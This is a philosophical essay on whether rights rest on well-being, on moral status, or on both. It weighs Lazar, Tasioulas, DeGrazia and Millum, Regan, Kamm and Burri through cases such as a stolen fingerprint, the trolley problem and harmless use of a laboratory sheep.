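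Hampton's account doesn't make moral injury a loss of welfare. She defines harm as interference with a person's well-being, including their body, state of mind, abilities, plans and resources, and Gero thinks that damage to the acknowledgement of someone's value can occur without any harm in this sense. The comparison with the Book of Kells supports him, because a manuscript has no welfare to lose. A welfarist who wants to use Hampton's account must add that having others acknowledge their value is good for people, even apart from the jobs, safety and self-confidence it brings. That seems plausible, at least for people whose neighbours despise them.

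This is less plausible for the sleeping Daniel, because nobody saw the stranger use his fingerprint, so nobody thinks less of Daniel, except perhaps the stranger. Gero draws here on Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes, who hold that an act expressing the wrong attitude towards a person's value wrongs that person whether or not it does damage. Their view explains Daniel's complaint very well, but does so by dropping the idea that he must have lost something.

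### The circularity objection

The welfarist will say that Daniel has a right that strangers not use his fingerprint because being used would make his life worse. Since he feels nothing and keeps his finger, the natural explanation is that being used would be an affront to him. Yet it seems to be an affront only because the stranger isn't entitled to do it. If Daniel had agreed, having his finger placed on the reader wouldn't have made his life worse. The loss then depends on the right, so it can't be the reason he has the right.

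Bowen warns against introducing interests "created by what we are owed". In Bowen's example, an airline attendant takes a dislike to a passenger and won't let her board. The plane crashes, killing everyone on it. The attendant saved the passenger's life but seems to have violated her right. Someone might say that she lost something anyway, because she had an interest in not suffering arbitrary discrimination, but this is the kind of interest Bowen warns against.

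Owens accepts that we can't describe the authority interest without using words like "right" and "obligation". This isn't circular, because a woman can have an interest in having the vote before she has it, and that interest can be a reason to give it to her, though it may not be enough of one. Testini reports that Laura Valentini makes this objection: showing that an obligation would be good for us doesn't show that anyone has it. Owens's point also covers only interests in having rights, and the welfarist still needs to explain what people lose when others breach their rights.

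A better reply starts with rights that have some other basis. Daniel's interest in keeping his finger can explain why he has a right to it. Once he has that right, someone who takes the finger contemptuously may harm him further, and that further harm can strengthen the right without being its source. This reply is not circular, but it does not help with the fingerprint case, which involves no ordinary loss.

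For that case the welfarist must describe the bad treatment without mentioning rights. The welfarist could say that the stranger moved Daniel's body for his own purposes and gave Daniel no say. But suppose a small man walks close behind a large one to get out of the wind. He also uses another person's body for his own purposes without asking, and it is hard to believe that this makes the large man's life go any worse. The welfarist has to explain the difference without saying that Daniel has a right over his finger while the large man has no right over the air behind him.

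The best answer is that control over who handles our bodies matters much more to our lives than control over who shelters behind them. This is reasonable for bodies but much less convincing for property. If a stranger takes a harmless nap in someone's empty house, we may not be able to explain what is so bad about the nap without saying whose house it is. So the objection is much stronger against a welfarist account of trespass than against one of assault.

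### The proportion objection

Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, observes that some obligations are trivial, such as the duty not to slightly invade someone's personal space. He thinks strong obligations are strong because they protect weighty interests, not simply because they are obligations. If he is right, a strong right against being used must protect a weighty interest. But being used seems to be a small loss when it involves no other loss. Daniel would surely rather have a stranger secretly use his fingerprint every night for a year than lose a finger in a door.

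Suppose that death is a loss of 100 and that we may kill one person as a side effect of saving two. Then a total gain of twice the victim's loss is enough to justify killing them. Suppose also that a surgeon may not kill one patient for the organs needed to save five others. The five would gain 500, so if the same rule applies, the victim's loss must be more than 250. Death accounts for only 100 of this, so being used would have to account for more than 150, which makes it worse than dying. If being used is always equally bad, Daniel should prefer death to having a stranger use his fingerprint.

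The welfarist could say that being used is worse the more one loses by it, so that it adds 150 to the loss from being killed but almost nothing to the loss from having a fingerprint borrowed. This avoids the absurd result about Daniel but leads to another. Someone facing certain death in an accident would lose 100, while someone facing an even chance of a surgeon killing them for their organs would have an expected loss of 125, half of 250. Anyone who cared only about their own welfare should therefore prefer the accident, but hardly anyone would choose it.

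A more promising reply is that the value of having a right may be much greater than the loss from a single breach. A slave whose master never gives him an order still lacks something important, because the master could give one at any time. Similarly, being a person whom others are not permitted to use might be very good for us, even if we would lose little each time somebody used us anyway. Owens's theory has this structure.

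On Owens's theory, however, a breach doesn't take the right away. If the surgeon kills one patient to save five, using people is still a wrong, and everyone else has the same standing as before. The value of having strong rights may explain why we should want them, but the surgeon could agree and still ask why he should respect this patient's right when he could save four more lives by ignoring it. Followers of Raz had the same difficulty with the burglar.

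### Lazar's argument that disrespect is not a harm

Lazar thinks that welfarists can avoid absurd results only by making the interest in respect unlike any other interest. They need an objective theory of welfare to deal with victims who have low self-esteem. They must also keep disrespect separate from ordinary goods, so that the amusement of a large enough crowd can't outweigh it. Lazar doubts that they can do this consistently. Governments may sometimes intrude on people's privacy for economic benefits, as supporters of British identity cards proposed, so such benefits can outweigh the disrespect involved. If murder sets back the same interest in respect, some larger economic benefit should be able to justify murder.

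A welfarist might answer that people do weigh disrespect against other goods. Lazar considers people who freely choose to sell sex, and replies that anyone who accepts money for an act has waived the right against it, so there is no disrespect to weigh. But people can accept a risk of disrespect without consenting to the disrespect. A woman who takes a short cut past a building site where men shout insults at her hasn't waived her right against being insulted. She has decided that saving ten minutes is worth the insults. So we can compare disrespect with other goods within one life, although it doesn't follow that anyone else may make that choice for her.

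Lazar's final argument is that we generally have reason to promote welfare, but may not violate one person's right just to prevent two similar violations. In the film *Minority Report*, the police use three people who can foresee killings to prevent thousands of murders, but the system exists only because someone murdered the mother of one of the three. If a rights violation were just a bad event to be minimised, that murder would have been justified. Lazar thinks most people will disagree, though he admits that neither side can do much more than assert its view.

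This is good evidence that we aren't permitted to do whatever minimises disrespect, but poor evidence that disrespect isn't a harm. Death is a harm, after all, and we still may not kill one person to prevent two deaths. Lazar could reply that the disrespect rules out the killing, since we should save two drowning people rather than one when doing so violates nobody's rights. But a police officer who can stop either one assault or two similar ones should normally stop the two. We have reason to reduce both deaths and disrespect, within limits on how we may do it.

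The welfarist can say something similar about identity cards. We may need a limit on adding up small gains to different people, such as the one Thomson proposes. But that limit restricts what we may do to one person for the sake of others, and implies nothing about what is bad for that person.

Lazar doesn't claim to have ruled out every form of welfarism, and he stays agnostic about whether the reasons against harm and against disrespect both ultimately derive from well-being. He asks what anyone would gain by insisting that they do. This might explain why we feel sorry for people whom others treat with contempt, as well as angry on their behalf. But the welfarist hoped to explain why some rights are so hard to override, which is a much more difficult task. If disrespect makes death a greater loss for Thomson's Charles, it presumably does the same for each of the villain's five victims.

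## The view that rights rest on both interest and status

Lazar's own theory bases rights partly on welfare. In *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury*, he argues that Daniel has a right to keep his finger both because losing it would be bad for him and because he is someone others must treat as an equal. Lazar thinks it obtuse to deny that interests help to justify rights, since rights obviously protect our interests. But he also thinks that interests alone would leave rights open to the trade-offs that make the burglar's case awkward.

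### Lazar's two grounds

By an injury, Lazar means the violation of a right. His account of who has rights comes in two parts.

- A person has a right if and only if they can have rights, and their status as a right-bearer and some aspect of their well-being together give sufficient reason for holding someone else to be under a duty. Each of the two is also necessary.
- An individual can have rights if and only if they are an equal member of the moral community.

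The first part adds status to Raz's definition. The second part implies that right-bearers, unlike wasps, have great moral worth, and that they all have it equally. Lazar leaves open whether the community is all of humanity or a particular political society.

Since both grounds are necessary, there are two ways to set back someone's interests without violating a right. First, the interest may be unable to support a duty. Your interest in a tasty Christmas roast, for example, is too trivial. An entrepreneur's interest in staying in business is serious, but the rival who undercuts her has the same interest, and also an interest in being free to compete. A right is something we can demand and enforce. Since enforced love isn't love, nobody can have a right to be loved, even though being loved matters enormously to most people.

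In other cases the interest is weighty enough, but the person who damages it shows no disregard for the victim's equality. A boxer who knocks out her opponent in a legal match doesn't violate the opponent's right, because the opponent waived it. If someone pushes you out of a window and you land on a passer-by and break her collarbone, you show no disregard for her equality. The same is true of a person with dementia who wanders onto a neighbour's land.

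Lazar thinks that when both grounds are in place, someone who breaches the duty both harms and disrespects the victim, and that the harm and the disrespect are separate reasons against the act. The breach is disrespectful because voluntarily violating someone's right shows indifference to their status as a right-bearer.

This may help to explain why Daniel's complaint seems worse than Ruth's. Lazar holds that a deliberate violation is more disrespectful than a careless one, and the stranger cut off Daniel's finger deliberately. But the stranger who slammed the door on Ruth wasn't careless, since he saw her hand on the frame. To separate the two cases, Lazar would need to distinguish aiming at an injury from merely knowing it will happen, and say why the first is more disrespectful.

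Not everyone who knowingly acts against a right seems to show disrespect, either. Thomson's rescuers, who break open a box on a porch to get a drug for a dying child, might leave an apologetic note and some money. They hardly seem indifferent to the owner's status. Lazar thinks that in cases like this the reasons behind the right "will be overridden, not eliminated", and may still support some claim to a remedy afterwards. He thinks a pure interest theory can't say this, because an owner whose interests have received their proper weight has nothing left to complain about. This seems an advantage of his theory, but if the rescuers showed no disrespect, the owner's remaining complaint must be about the harm of losing the box, and an interest theorist can recognise that harm too.

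Adding a second reason also doesn't stop trade-offs by itself. Suppose again that the finger is worth 100 to Daniel, and that the disrespect counts for another 50. The burglar now has to gain more than 150 instead of more than 100, but a large enough gain would still outweigh both reasons. Lazar avoids this result by denying that harm and disrespect are amounts of the same thing. Yet he also accepts that other considerations can sometimes override the two together, and we can't tell from his theory when they do.

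### Insult and trespass

Although disrespect has its own ground, Lazar holds that every rights violation sets back some interest, and he calls any such setback a harm. A person can be harmed in this sense without ending up worse off overall, so the claim that every violation involves harm is weaker than it sounds. Lazar defends the claim against two apparent counterexamples.

The first is insult. A passing stranger who shouts abuse at a cyclist seems to show disrespect without doing any damage. Lazar doubts that insults violate rights. But if some do, he thinks we can easily find an interest that they set back, whichever theory of welfare we accept. Insults are upsetting, people want to avoid them, and they make a community a worse place to live.

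This is persuasive as long as the cyclist hears the insult. If she is wearing headphones, the stranger has upset nobody, and it is harder to see which interest he has damaged. Lazar can reply that the stranger hasn't violated a right then either, and most people would probably agree.

Harmless trespass is a harder case for Lazar, because he thinks a right against it has to rest on the interest in exclusive control of one's property, and he isn't sure that people have this interest. If they don't, he thinks we should give up the right.

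That may be acceptable for a walk across an empty field, but much less so for the stranger who pressed the sleeping Daniel's finger to the fingerprint reader. Most of us are surer that the stranger wronged Daniel than we are of any theory about Daniel's interests. If we could find no interest that the stranger set back, we would have more reason to doubt Lazar's definition than to doubt that Daniel was wronged.

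Lazar could say that people have an interest in exclusive control of their own bodies. He is better placed to say this than the welfarist, who needs that interest to account for the whole strength of Daniel's right, whereas Lazar needs it only to support a duty together with Daniel's status. But Lazar also says that the damage mustn't be negligible. He thinks it would be absurd to say that someone in a hurry who bumps into you in the street has breached a duty, even though bodily integrity is supremely important. A stranger who gently lifts Daniel's hand while he sleeps does no more damage than a bump. If this nevertheless violates a right, the difference seems to lie in what the stranger was doing with Daniel, and that isn't obviously a larger setback to Daniel's interests.

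### Repairing the harm and the disrespect

Lazar treats harm and disrespect as separate, so a burglar who cuts off Daniel's finger owes him compensation for the harm and an apology for the disrespect, and neither can replace the other.

Lazar thinks this is a problem for a popular view about tort law, the law under which people sue those who injure them. On that view, compensation addresses the harm and punishment addresses the whole wrong. Lazar replies that the wrong has a public part and a private part. The burglary causes public harms, since Daniel's neighbours are more afraid and plan with less confidence, and other burglars may follow the example. The burglar has also flouted a moral code that the neighbours share and, by attacking one member of the community, has symbolically attacked them all. Lazar calls this a public wrong and thinks punishment may put it right.

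But the burglar degraded Daniel's standing, not the neighbours', and it is hard to see how making the burglar suffer would restore it. Lazar adds that if we punished him for Daniel's sake, punishment would look too much like revenge. Daniel's forgiveness can also reduce what the burglar owes him, but it would be arbitrary if criminals served shorter sentences because their victims forgave them.

Harm and disrespect also differ in who can repair them. An insurer or a public fund could pay Daniel's bills as well as the burglar could, but according to Lazar, only the burglar can repair the private wrong, because only he can reaffirm the equality he denied.

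The division is a little too neat, because one act can repair both the material harm and the disrespect. A burglar who sells his car to pay Daniel's surgeon also shows that he takes Daniel seriously, and one who apologises but keeps money he could easily have paid has made a poor apology. This fits Lazar's theory better than it may appear to. The same cheque from an insurance company would help Daniel's finances just as much but do nothing to repair the disrespect, as we would expect if the burglar's payment helps partly through what it expresses.

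### Tasioulas on dignity

Tasioulas similarly argues in *On the Foundations of Human Rights* that human dignity and universal human interests are equally fundamental grounds of human rights. He uses "dignity" to mean a valuable status that people have because they belong to the human species, with its characteristic body, lifespan and capacities, including language and the ability to respond to reasons. A newborn has as much of it as a scientific genius, and nobody loses it by behaving badly.

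Tasioulas argues for the existence of a human right in three steps. First, having a certain thing serves one or more basic interests of every human being in a given historical period. Freedom from torture, for example, protects health, freedom from pain, and the ability to make one's own decisions and sustain close relationships. Second, each person's interest in having it is important enough to justify imposing duties on others. Third, those duties are feasible, given what people and societies are like. It follows that everyone in that period has a right to it.

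Tasioulas thinks these steps depend on dignity. Interests can generate duties only if the individuals who have those interests matter in themselves, and human beings matter in this way because of their dignity. He thinks dignity also explains why we may not torture one innocent person to save three others from torture. Someone who adds up interests and chooses the largest total treats those interests as if they were separate from the people who have them.

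This is a better use of status than weighing it as one more consideration alongside interests, because it changes how we may count interests. But it doesn't settle the question, because the three other people also matter in themselves, and their interests are just as inseparable from them as the first person's are. We can agree that no one suffers the three people's combined agony and still ask why we shouldn't prevent it.

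Tasioulas also gives examples of people disregarding dignity without violating rights. In one, a man with a racist upbringing disowns his racist attitudes but is distressed at the thought of his child marrying a black person and is frosty towards his black neighbours. He fails to treat them as equals, yet it would be strange to say he has breached their rights. In another, neo-Nazis desecrate a Jewish cemetery. They express the belief that the people buried there were less than human, but arguably they violate nobody's human rights, because the dead have no interests left to harm.

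We would expect both verdicts from Lazar's theory, but neither is strong evidence that a right must always have an interest behind it. The neighbours have an interest in a friendlier neighbour, but that interest couldn't put him under a duty to be friendly. The dead lack interests, but they also no longer exist, whereas Daniel existed throughout his nap. Their nonexistence is another reason to doubt that they hold rights. Tasioulas doesn't insist on his verdict about the cemetery, and he allows that dignity may be the only basis for prohibiting some purely symbolic wrongs.

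### DeGrazia and Millum's two values

DeGrazia and Millum's *Outline of the Dual Value Theory* is based on two values, well-being and respect for rights-holders. Neither always takes priority, and there is no formula for deciding between them. Well-being sometimes comes first, so a government may restrict people's freedom of movement to contain an epidemic. But researchers may not expose young children to a high risk of death in an experiment that offers them no compensating benefit, however useful the results would be. DeGrazia and Millum reach verdicts like these by looking for the most plausible and coherent set of judgments overall.

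Well-being gives every sentient creature a claim on us. DeGrazia and Millum think a pig's moderate suffering matters as much as a person's. But they reserve the word "right" for claims that appeals to the common good ordinarily don't override, so we can have duties to a creature that has no rights. In the wider vocabulary of claim-rights, such a creature has a claim against us, but any larger gain to others overrides it.

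In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum argue that persons get the stronger protection because they have a narrative identity: they understand their lives as a sort of story with a past and a future. They imagine Abe, a former rower whose dearest wish is to raise a family. He has just become a father when his country conscripts him to train for the Olympics, far from home. This damages a project that runs through his whole life. Creatures that live from moment to moment have no such projects, and it matters little to them whether the next pleasant experience is theirs or another creature's. Dogs and toddlers are in between. They have some sense of themselves over time, so they have rights, but weaker ones that smaller benefits can override.

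This theory sounds like Lazar's, but its second value, respect, depends more heavily on welfare. Lazar's victims have an equal standing that doesn't come from their interests, whereas Abe has rights because of a special kind of interest that only creatures with long-term plans can have. One might ask why DeGrazia and Millum need respect at all, when they could simply say that conscription is a very large loss for Abe. They answer that people can't pursue long-term plans if others may commandeer them whenever the total benefits outweigh the harms. That is a good reason to want rights that resist trade-offs, but it is still a reason about Abe's welfare.

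It also makes protecting some human beings harder to justify. DeGrazia and Millum give babies rights because we expect them to become persons. For people whose cognitive disabilities will always prevent this, DeGrazia and Millum rely mainly on practical reasons for the law to protect everyone, and they admit that those reasons might not apply in every society. Tasioulas avoids this difficulty because he holds that these people have the same dignity as anyone else.

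### Using animals without harming them

Animals are a good test for these theories. Most of the animals we use clearly have interests in food, comfort and freedom from pain, but it is much less clear that they have an interest in how we regard them.

Suppose a laboratory keeps a sheep named Mabel in a good field with other sheep, and once a month takes a little of her blood to grow bacteria. The needle doesn't hurt, a vet looks after her, and she will die of old age. She wouldn't have had a better life anywhere else, so the laboratory uses her without harming her.

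*Animal Rights*, a survey of the debate for a handbook on rights, describes a disagreement that bears on Mabel's case. Some people who care about animals think that exploiting them is wrong only to the extent that we treat them inhumanely. Others think exploitation can wrong animals, as it can wrong human beings, even when it causes them no unnecessary harm. The two groups can agree about most actual farms and zoos, which do cause unnecessary harm, but they disagree about Mabel. Philosophers who believe in animal rights also disagree with one another about her.

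DeGrazia and Millum would let the laboratory continue. They approve of research on rodents that carries no significant risk and meets the animals' basic needs, such as a genetic study that needs a few blood samples. They would let researchers cause fifty mice moderate pain only if the expected benefits outweighed the pain and all other drawbacks, and no alternative offered a better balance. They doubt that most research on rodents passes this test. Mabel is presumably aware enough of herself over time to have some weak rights too, but harmless blood samples don't threaten anything those rights protect.

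DeGrazia and Millum consider great apes borderline persons, but they would still allow low-risk studies on captive apes that have good lives. If an ape understands what a study involves and clearly doesn't want to take part, they think scientists should respect its refusal. At the National Zoo in Washington, a scientist invites orangutans into each session with a hand gesture, and they can decline. An interest in having a say looks like a relational interest, which an ape might have and a mouse might not.

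Cochrane (2009), in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, argues for drawing the line in roughly this place. He claims that freedom is good for human beings for reasons beyond making us happy or getting us what we want. In the film *The Truman Show*, Truman has a pleasant life, but doesn't know that it is a television programme and that his wife and friends are actors. Most people think this is bad for him. In Cochrane's view, it is bad because Truman is autonomous, meaning that he can form, revise and pursue his own idea of a good life, and the programme prevents him from doing so.

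Most animals can't do this, so Cochrane thinks freedom is good for them only when it brings something else, such as relief from suffering. If we bred and trained a child to be a gymnast, with no other life available, we would harm the child even if the child enjoyed the training. It is much less clear that we harm a horse by breeding and training it to jump fences, if we treat it well. Similarly, a pet dog with a loving owner can pursue its desires for food, exercise and company, whereas a slave with a kind master can't choose how to live. Cochrane allows that great apes, whales and dolphins may be autonomous, and that we should perhaps treat them as if they were.

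He has since built a purely interest-based theory of animal rights on Raz's definition. In this theory, sentient animals have rights not to be made to suffer or killed by humans, which rule out painful or deadly experiments, but most have no right to be free or not to be used. So the laboratory may keep Mabel and take her blood, but it may not slaughter her when she gets old.

*Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* replies that Cochrane has picked the wrong kind of liberty. A creature capable of agency can benefit from the absence of interference, or from not being at someone else's mercy, even if it doesn't choose its own idea of a good life. The objection has some force, since Mabel's pleasant life depends on the laboratory's continued goodwill. But Cochrane would already forbid the laboratory to hurt or kill her. Once that danger is gone, the critic has to say what Mabel loses by living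 in a field that somebody else chose, and the obvious answers all concern comfort or pleasure, which Cochrane can accommodate.

Regan's account in *The Case for Animal Rights* (2004) doesn't require Mabel to lose anything. He believes that many animals are "subjects-of-a-life", meaning that they have beliefs, desires, memories and expectations, and that what happens to them matters to them. To be cautious, he limits his main claims to mentally normal mammals aged one or older, though he thinks birds probably qualify and fish may. In his view, all subjects-of-a-life have equal inherent value, however happy, talented or useful they are. He distinguishes this value from the quality of an individual's life, so a miserable person has a worse life than a happy one but is not worth less.

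Regan derives from this a right to respectful treatment. We may never treat a subject-of-a-life as if it existed to be a resource for others, and we may not justify deliberately harming one individual by the combined benefits to many. Raising "happy" cows is therefore not enough, and he wants to abolish the use of animals for food, fashion, entertainment and research.

In arguing for abolition, Regan says that these practices harm animals in the course of treating them as resources, so he could reach his conclusion about actual farms without settling Mabel's case. But he has written elsewhere that the fundamental wrong is the system that lets us see animals as ours to use, not their suffering. On that view the laboratory wrongs Mabel, however good her field is.

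Regan's lifeboat case shows how far he separates use from harm. He would throw a dog overboard if that were the only way to save a human life. The philosopher Peter Singer objects that Regan should therefore be willing to experiment on a dog to save people from a disease. Regan replies that none of the survivors is in the lifeboat because somebody violated their rights. The dog dies in both cases, but it is treated as a resource only in the laboratory. The difference is much like the one between Ruth and Daniel.

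| Would it be permissible to… | DeGrazia and Millum | Cochrane | Regan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use Mabel in a painful experiment? | Only if the benefits are great enough | No | No |
| Kill her painlessly for research? | Only if the benefits are great enough | No | No |
| Take her blood without harming her? | Yes | Yes | No |

For Lazar, Mabel has rights only if she is an equal member of the moral community. If she isn't, even a person who tortured her would not violate her rights, though Lazar could still condemn the torture because he thinks cruelty is bad even where it isn't unjust. If she is a member, the laboratory violates her rights only by setting back one of her interests, so we still have to ask whether she has an interest in not being used. Tasioulas leaves room for animal rights, since human dignity is only one way of mattering in oneself, but he too would normally look for an interest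 behind the right.

If only creatures that can make plans have relational interests, then Mabel has none, but neither does a woman whose disability has always been too severe for her to make plans. Suppose a care worker hangs his coat on this woman's outstretched arm. She is comfortable, and neither notices nor minds. Most people will think that he has wronged her. Cochrane can't easily agree, because he holds that human beings who lack autonomy have no more right against harmless use than animals do. Lazar and Tasioulas can say that the care worker has failed to respect her status, but to say that he has violated her right, they must find an interest that the coat sets back. Regan can say that he has violated her right without finding such an interest, provided she is a subject-of-a-life. But Regan would have to say the same about a horse, and hardly anyone thinks that a rider wrongs a placid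 horse by hanging a coat on its saddle.

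## The view that rights express a person's status, whatever the harm

Kamm and Nagel, like Regan, think that people can have rights that don't depend on their interests. They think that rights against interference mark people as inviolable, even when harming them would serve a greater good. Daniel's right helps to protect his finger, but on this view, reducing the number of lost fingers isn't why he has it. The right may still bind the stranger even when ignoring it would save several other people's fingers.

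### Rights that are stronger than the interests behind them

If rights express status, a right could be stronger than its holder's interest in what it protects. Kamm's example, quoted in Pallikkathayil's *Rethinking Rights* (2025), is a right to be treated as an equal. Suppose a school lets its donors' children swim for an extra hour each week, and has no room in the pool for anyone else. The other children may have a right to equal treatment, and the school could respect it by cancelling the extra hour, which would take something from the donors' children and give nothing to the rest. Kamm accepts that a right to equal treatment may have this result, even though it goes against everyone's well-being. If a right were only as strong as its holder's interest, this one would seem to have no strength.

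One could reply that the other children do benefit, because they no longer feel like second-class pupils. Kamm allows that equal treatment may be good for people psychologically, but she denies that this is why they have a right to it. In her view, it may simply be fitting to treat a person no differently from anyone else. This won't convince everybody, since many people think cancelling the hour would be pointless, and some who approve of it are probably thinking of the children's self-respect.

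Free speech may be a better example. A bigot who wants to hand out a pamphlet loses very little if the police confiscate it, and his neighbours might be happier. Nagel (1995), in *Personal Rights and Public Space*, nevertheless treats free expression, including bigoted speech, as part of the same inviolable status that protects people from violence. If he is right, the bigot's right is much stronger than his interest in the pamphlet. But Raz could reply, as he does about journalists, that the right protects a public good as well as the speaker.

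Rights and interests differ most clearly in the case of Thomson's Charles, because his interest in living is no greater than that of any of the villain's five victims.

### The puzzle of preventing more violations

Burri (2016), in *Personal sovereignty and our moral rights to non-interference*, describes a similar case. A killer has tied five people to a track and sent a runaway trolley towards them. You are on a bridge over the track, next to a massive man. If you push him off, the trolley will kill him and stop before it reaches the five. Most people think you may not push him. The survey Burri cites didn't specify how the five ended up on the track, but she agrees with Kamm and Thomson that this makes no difference.

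It is hard to explain why you may not push him. The obvious reason for having a right not to be killed is that killings are bad. But if killings are bad, we should presumably want as few of them as possible, and pushing the man would mean one killing instead of five. If we may not infringe a right even to prevent five infringements of the same right, the right seems to defeat its own purpose. Robert Nozick was the first to raise this problem, which philosophers now call the paradox of deontology. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results.

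A natural answer is that you would be the one doing the killing. Nagel once defended a version of this. He argued that an evil we aim at becomes worse from our own point of view, and may then seem worse than a larger evil we fail to prevent.

Kamm has a good counterexample. Suppose you tied up the five and sent the trolley, and you now bitterly regret it. If you push the man, you will have killed one person instead of five. Someone who cared only about what they had done would push him, but pushing him still seems wrong. So the explanation apparently has to do with the man and what others may do to him, rather than with avoiding wrongdoing yourself.

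### How inviolability answers the puzzle

Kamm's solution is that rights express our inviolability, and preventing bad events is not their main purpose. Our inviolability depends on what it is permissible to do to us, not on what anyone actually does. If the killer succeeds, he wrongs the five terribly, but they remain as inviolable as before, because it was still impermissible to kill them.

If it were permissible to push the man, it would be permissible to kill any of us whenever that would prevent enough other killings. This would make everyone less inviolable, including the five on the track. *Discerning subordination and inviolability* quotes Kamm on this point: "It is the permission, not any actual violation of persons, that makes this so." Since preventing violations can't protect anyone's inviolability, pushing the man can't protect it either. So a right that forbids you to push him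 doesn't defeat its own purpose.

This doesn't mean that the deaths of the five are acceptable. Burri compares the case to an exam. You may not cheat even if you will otherwise fail, but it doesn't follow that it was fine not to study.

Some people will find little comfort in this. In *Intricate Ethics*, a review of Kamm's work, Brand-Ballard says the apparent implication is that it is better to be "dead, but inviolable" than "alive, but violable". The five people who would be saved by pushing the man might well disagree. Kamm could answer that she isn't telling them what to prefer. They may desperately want you to push him, just as a patient may desperately want somebody else's heart.

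A more serious worry is that the solution only repeats what it was supposed to explain. *Discerning subordination and inviolability* objects that Kamm's claim, as stated, is almost that morality gives people the status of being protected from consequentialism, the view that we should do whatever has the best results. The objection is fair, because if "inviolable" just means that others may not kill you to prevent more killings, then the man's inviolability can't explain why you may not push him. Burri herself describes inviolability and rights against interference as two sides of the same coin. We need another reason to think people are inviolable.

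Burri finds one in rational agency, the capacity to set goals and live by one's own idea of a good life. She draws on the philosopher Warren Quinn, who argued that because a person's body and mind are parts of that person, it is fitting that the person should have the main say over them, whether or not this best promotes everyone's welfare. If others could kill or injure someone whenever that was best for the group, the person would be merely "a cell in the collective whole". Burri calls each person's authority over their own body and mind personal sovereignty.

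This explains very well why it should be up to Daniel what happens to his finger. It less clearly explains why you may not push the man, since the five should also have a say over their bodies and the killer is ignoring it. Burri could reply that pushing the man would deny him his authority, whereas leaving him alone doesn't deny the five theirs. That is true, but it comes close to assuming that respecting people's authority matters more than protecting it.

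Rational agency also doesn't obviously give any status to the woman with the coat on her arm. Burri assumes only that all persons are equally inviolable and leaves open whether other human beings are too. Someone who is sure the care worker wronged the woman needs a different basis for her status.

Burri doesn't think anyone is completely inviolable. People are sentient as well as rational, so it matters how well their lives go, and this gives us a reason to save the larger number. Our sovereignty only sometimes outweighs that reason. For example, it is permissible to step on a bystander's toes to save five people from a murderer, and most people agree that killing one person becomes permissible when enough lives are at stake.

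But the bystander is just as much a rational agent as the man on the bridge, and the obvious difference is how much each would lose. Burri can put this in terms of control, since sore toes hardly affect a person's ability to run their own life. Even so, much of the explanation still depends on the size of the intrusion. Inviolability alone doesn't explain why some rights resist trade-offs more than others, though it may explain why rights resist them at all.

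In *The Coptown Case*, Binder (2015) doubts that being inviolable gives people any dignity they wouldn't have if others simply counted their welfare. Binder also uses examples about punishment to argue that deontologists can't avoid trade-offs. Any court that convicts people will sometimes convict an innocent person, and a court that demands more evidence will release more murderers. Setting the standard of proof therefore seems to involve balancing some people's rights against others'. A defender of inviolability could say that running a small risk of punishing the innocent is very different from framing someone we know to be innocent. This seems right, but it makes inviolability much less useful for deciding how to run a court than for deciding when to push someone off a bridge to save others.

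### Kagan's objection about being saveable

Kamm thinks we are more important beings if we are more inviolable, in the sense that others may not kill us even to prevent more killings. Shelly Kagan points out that we might also be more important if we are more "saveable", meaning that others may do more to save us. If you may not push the man, all six people are more inviolable but less saveable than if you may. Kagan sees no reason to think inviolability is the better sign of importance.

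Suppose the reason not to kill a person has a weight of 10 and the reason to save a person has a weight of 1. The reasons to save the five then have a combined weight of 5, so you may not push the man. If the reason to save each person has a weight of 3 instead, the combined weight is 15, so you may push him. The reason not to kill anyone still has a weight of 10, and the reason to save anyone has tripled, so everybody seems to have become more important, which is the opposite of what Kamm says.

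This doesn't quite follow, because a reason is strong only in comparison with other reasons. The reason not to kill the man is now outweighed by reasons it used to outweigh, so in a sense it has become weaker even though its number hasn't changed. Burri thinks the gain in saveability and the loss in inviolability cancel out. If so, we are equally important whichever rule is true, and Kamm can't appeal to our importance to show that pushing the man is wrong.

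Kamm replies that a morality on which people are more saveable but less inviolable has a lower conception of them. This assumes what Kagan questions. Kamm also suggests that people may be inviolable because they have a rational will, and saveable because they are complex, feeling creatures who care whether they live or die, and that having a rational will may be the more important property. But a more valuable property needn't produce stricter rules. A museum could guard a cheap painting more closely than an expensive one, and visitors would then have to be more careful around the cheap one.

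A defender of Kamm might say instead that no individual's saveability is affected. Even if you could kill one person to save five, you still couldn't kill one to save one, so no single life would have become a stronger reason to kill. Burri answers that the five can together outweigh the man only if each of them contributes something. This is persuasive if we can add up the reasons to save different people, which Thomson's High-Threshold Thesis denies.

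Burri concedes Kagan's objection. She now asks which rules suit the kind of creatures we are, instead of which rules would make us most important. She therefore appeals to rational agency, which makes it fitting for us to have a say over our own bodies, regardless of how important this makes us.

The change is an improvement, but Kagan could raise a similar question about what is fitting. The five are creatures who have plans and fear death, and it seems fitting to rescue such creatures. In *The value of inviolability*, Nagel is willing to say that people have "rights" to certain minimum benefits, provided that this doesn't settle whether those rights or rights against interference come first when the two conflict. Burri agrees that both considerations matter. So rational agency gives her a reason against pushing the man, but she still has to rely partly on our judgement about the case to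 conclude that this reason is stronger than the reason to rescue the five.

### Otsuka's objection about enforcement

Michael Otsuka objects to the appeal to sovereignty. Suppose someone keeps shoving Bob around, and nobody, including Bob, has any right to stop it. Shoving Bob could still be wrong, just as trampling a beautiful flower might be, but it would be odd to call him sovereign over his own body. Sovereignty seems to require a right to defend oneself or to have others do so.

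Otsuka infers that we become more sovereign as we gain more ways to enforce our rights, such as using force against attackers, or harming innocent bystanders when that is the only way to stop an attack. Permission to harm bystanders makes everyone less inviolable, because any of us could be the bystander, but it also makes our rights easier to enforce.

Otsuka gives inviolability slightly more weight, so he doesn't think we would be more sovereign if it were permissible to kill one bystander to save one victim. But he thinks we would be more sovereign if it were permissible to maim a bystander, without killing them, to stop a murder. Burri thinks Otsuka is committed to saying the same about killing one bystander to save several people. If so, permission to push the man would make us more sovereign, and Burri's explanation of why you may not push him would fail.

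Burri accepts that sovereignty includes a right of enforcement, but denies that this right extends to bystanders. She compares persons to states. In 1625, Hugo Grotius argued that a state may fight back against an attacker but may not drag a neutral state into the war. If a neutral state's neighbours could seize its harbours whenever someone attacked them, it would lack full sovereignty, which means exclusive authority over its territory.

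Attackers are different, because they control whether they lose any of their authority. By disregarding someone else's authority, they become liable to defensive force, which means they temporarily lose some of their own protection. The man on the bridge hasn't attacked anyone. If others were allowed to throw him off to enforce the rights of the five, he would have less authority over himself, and so would everyone else.

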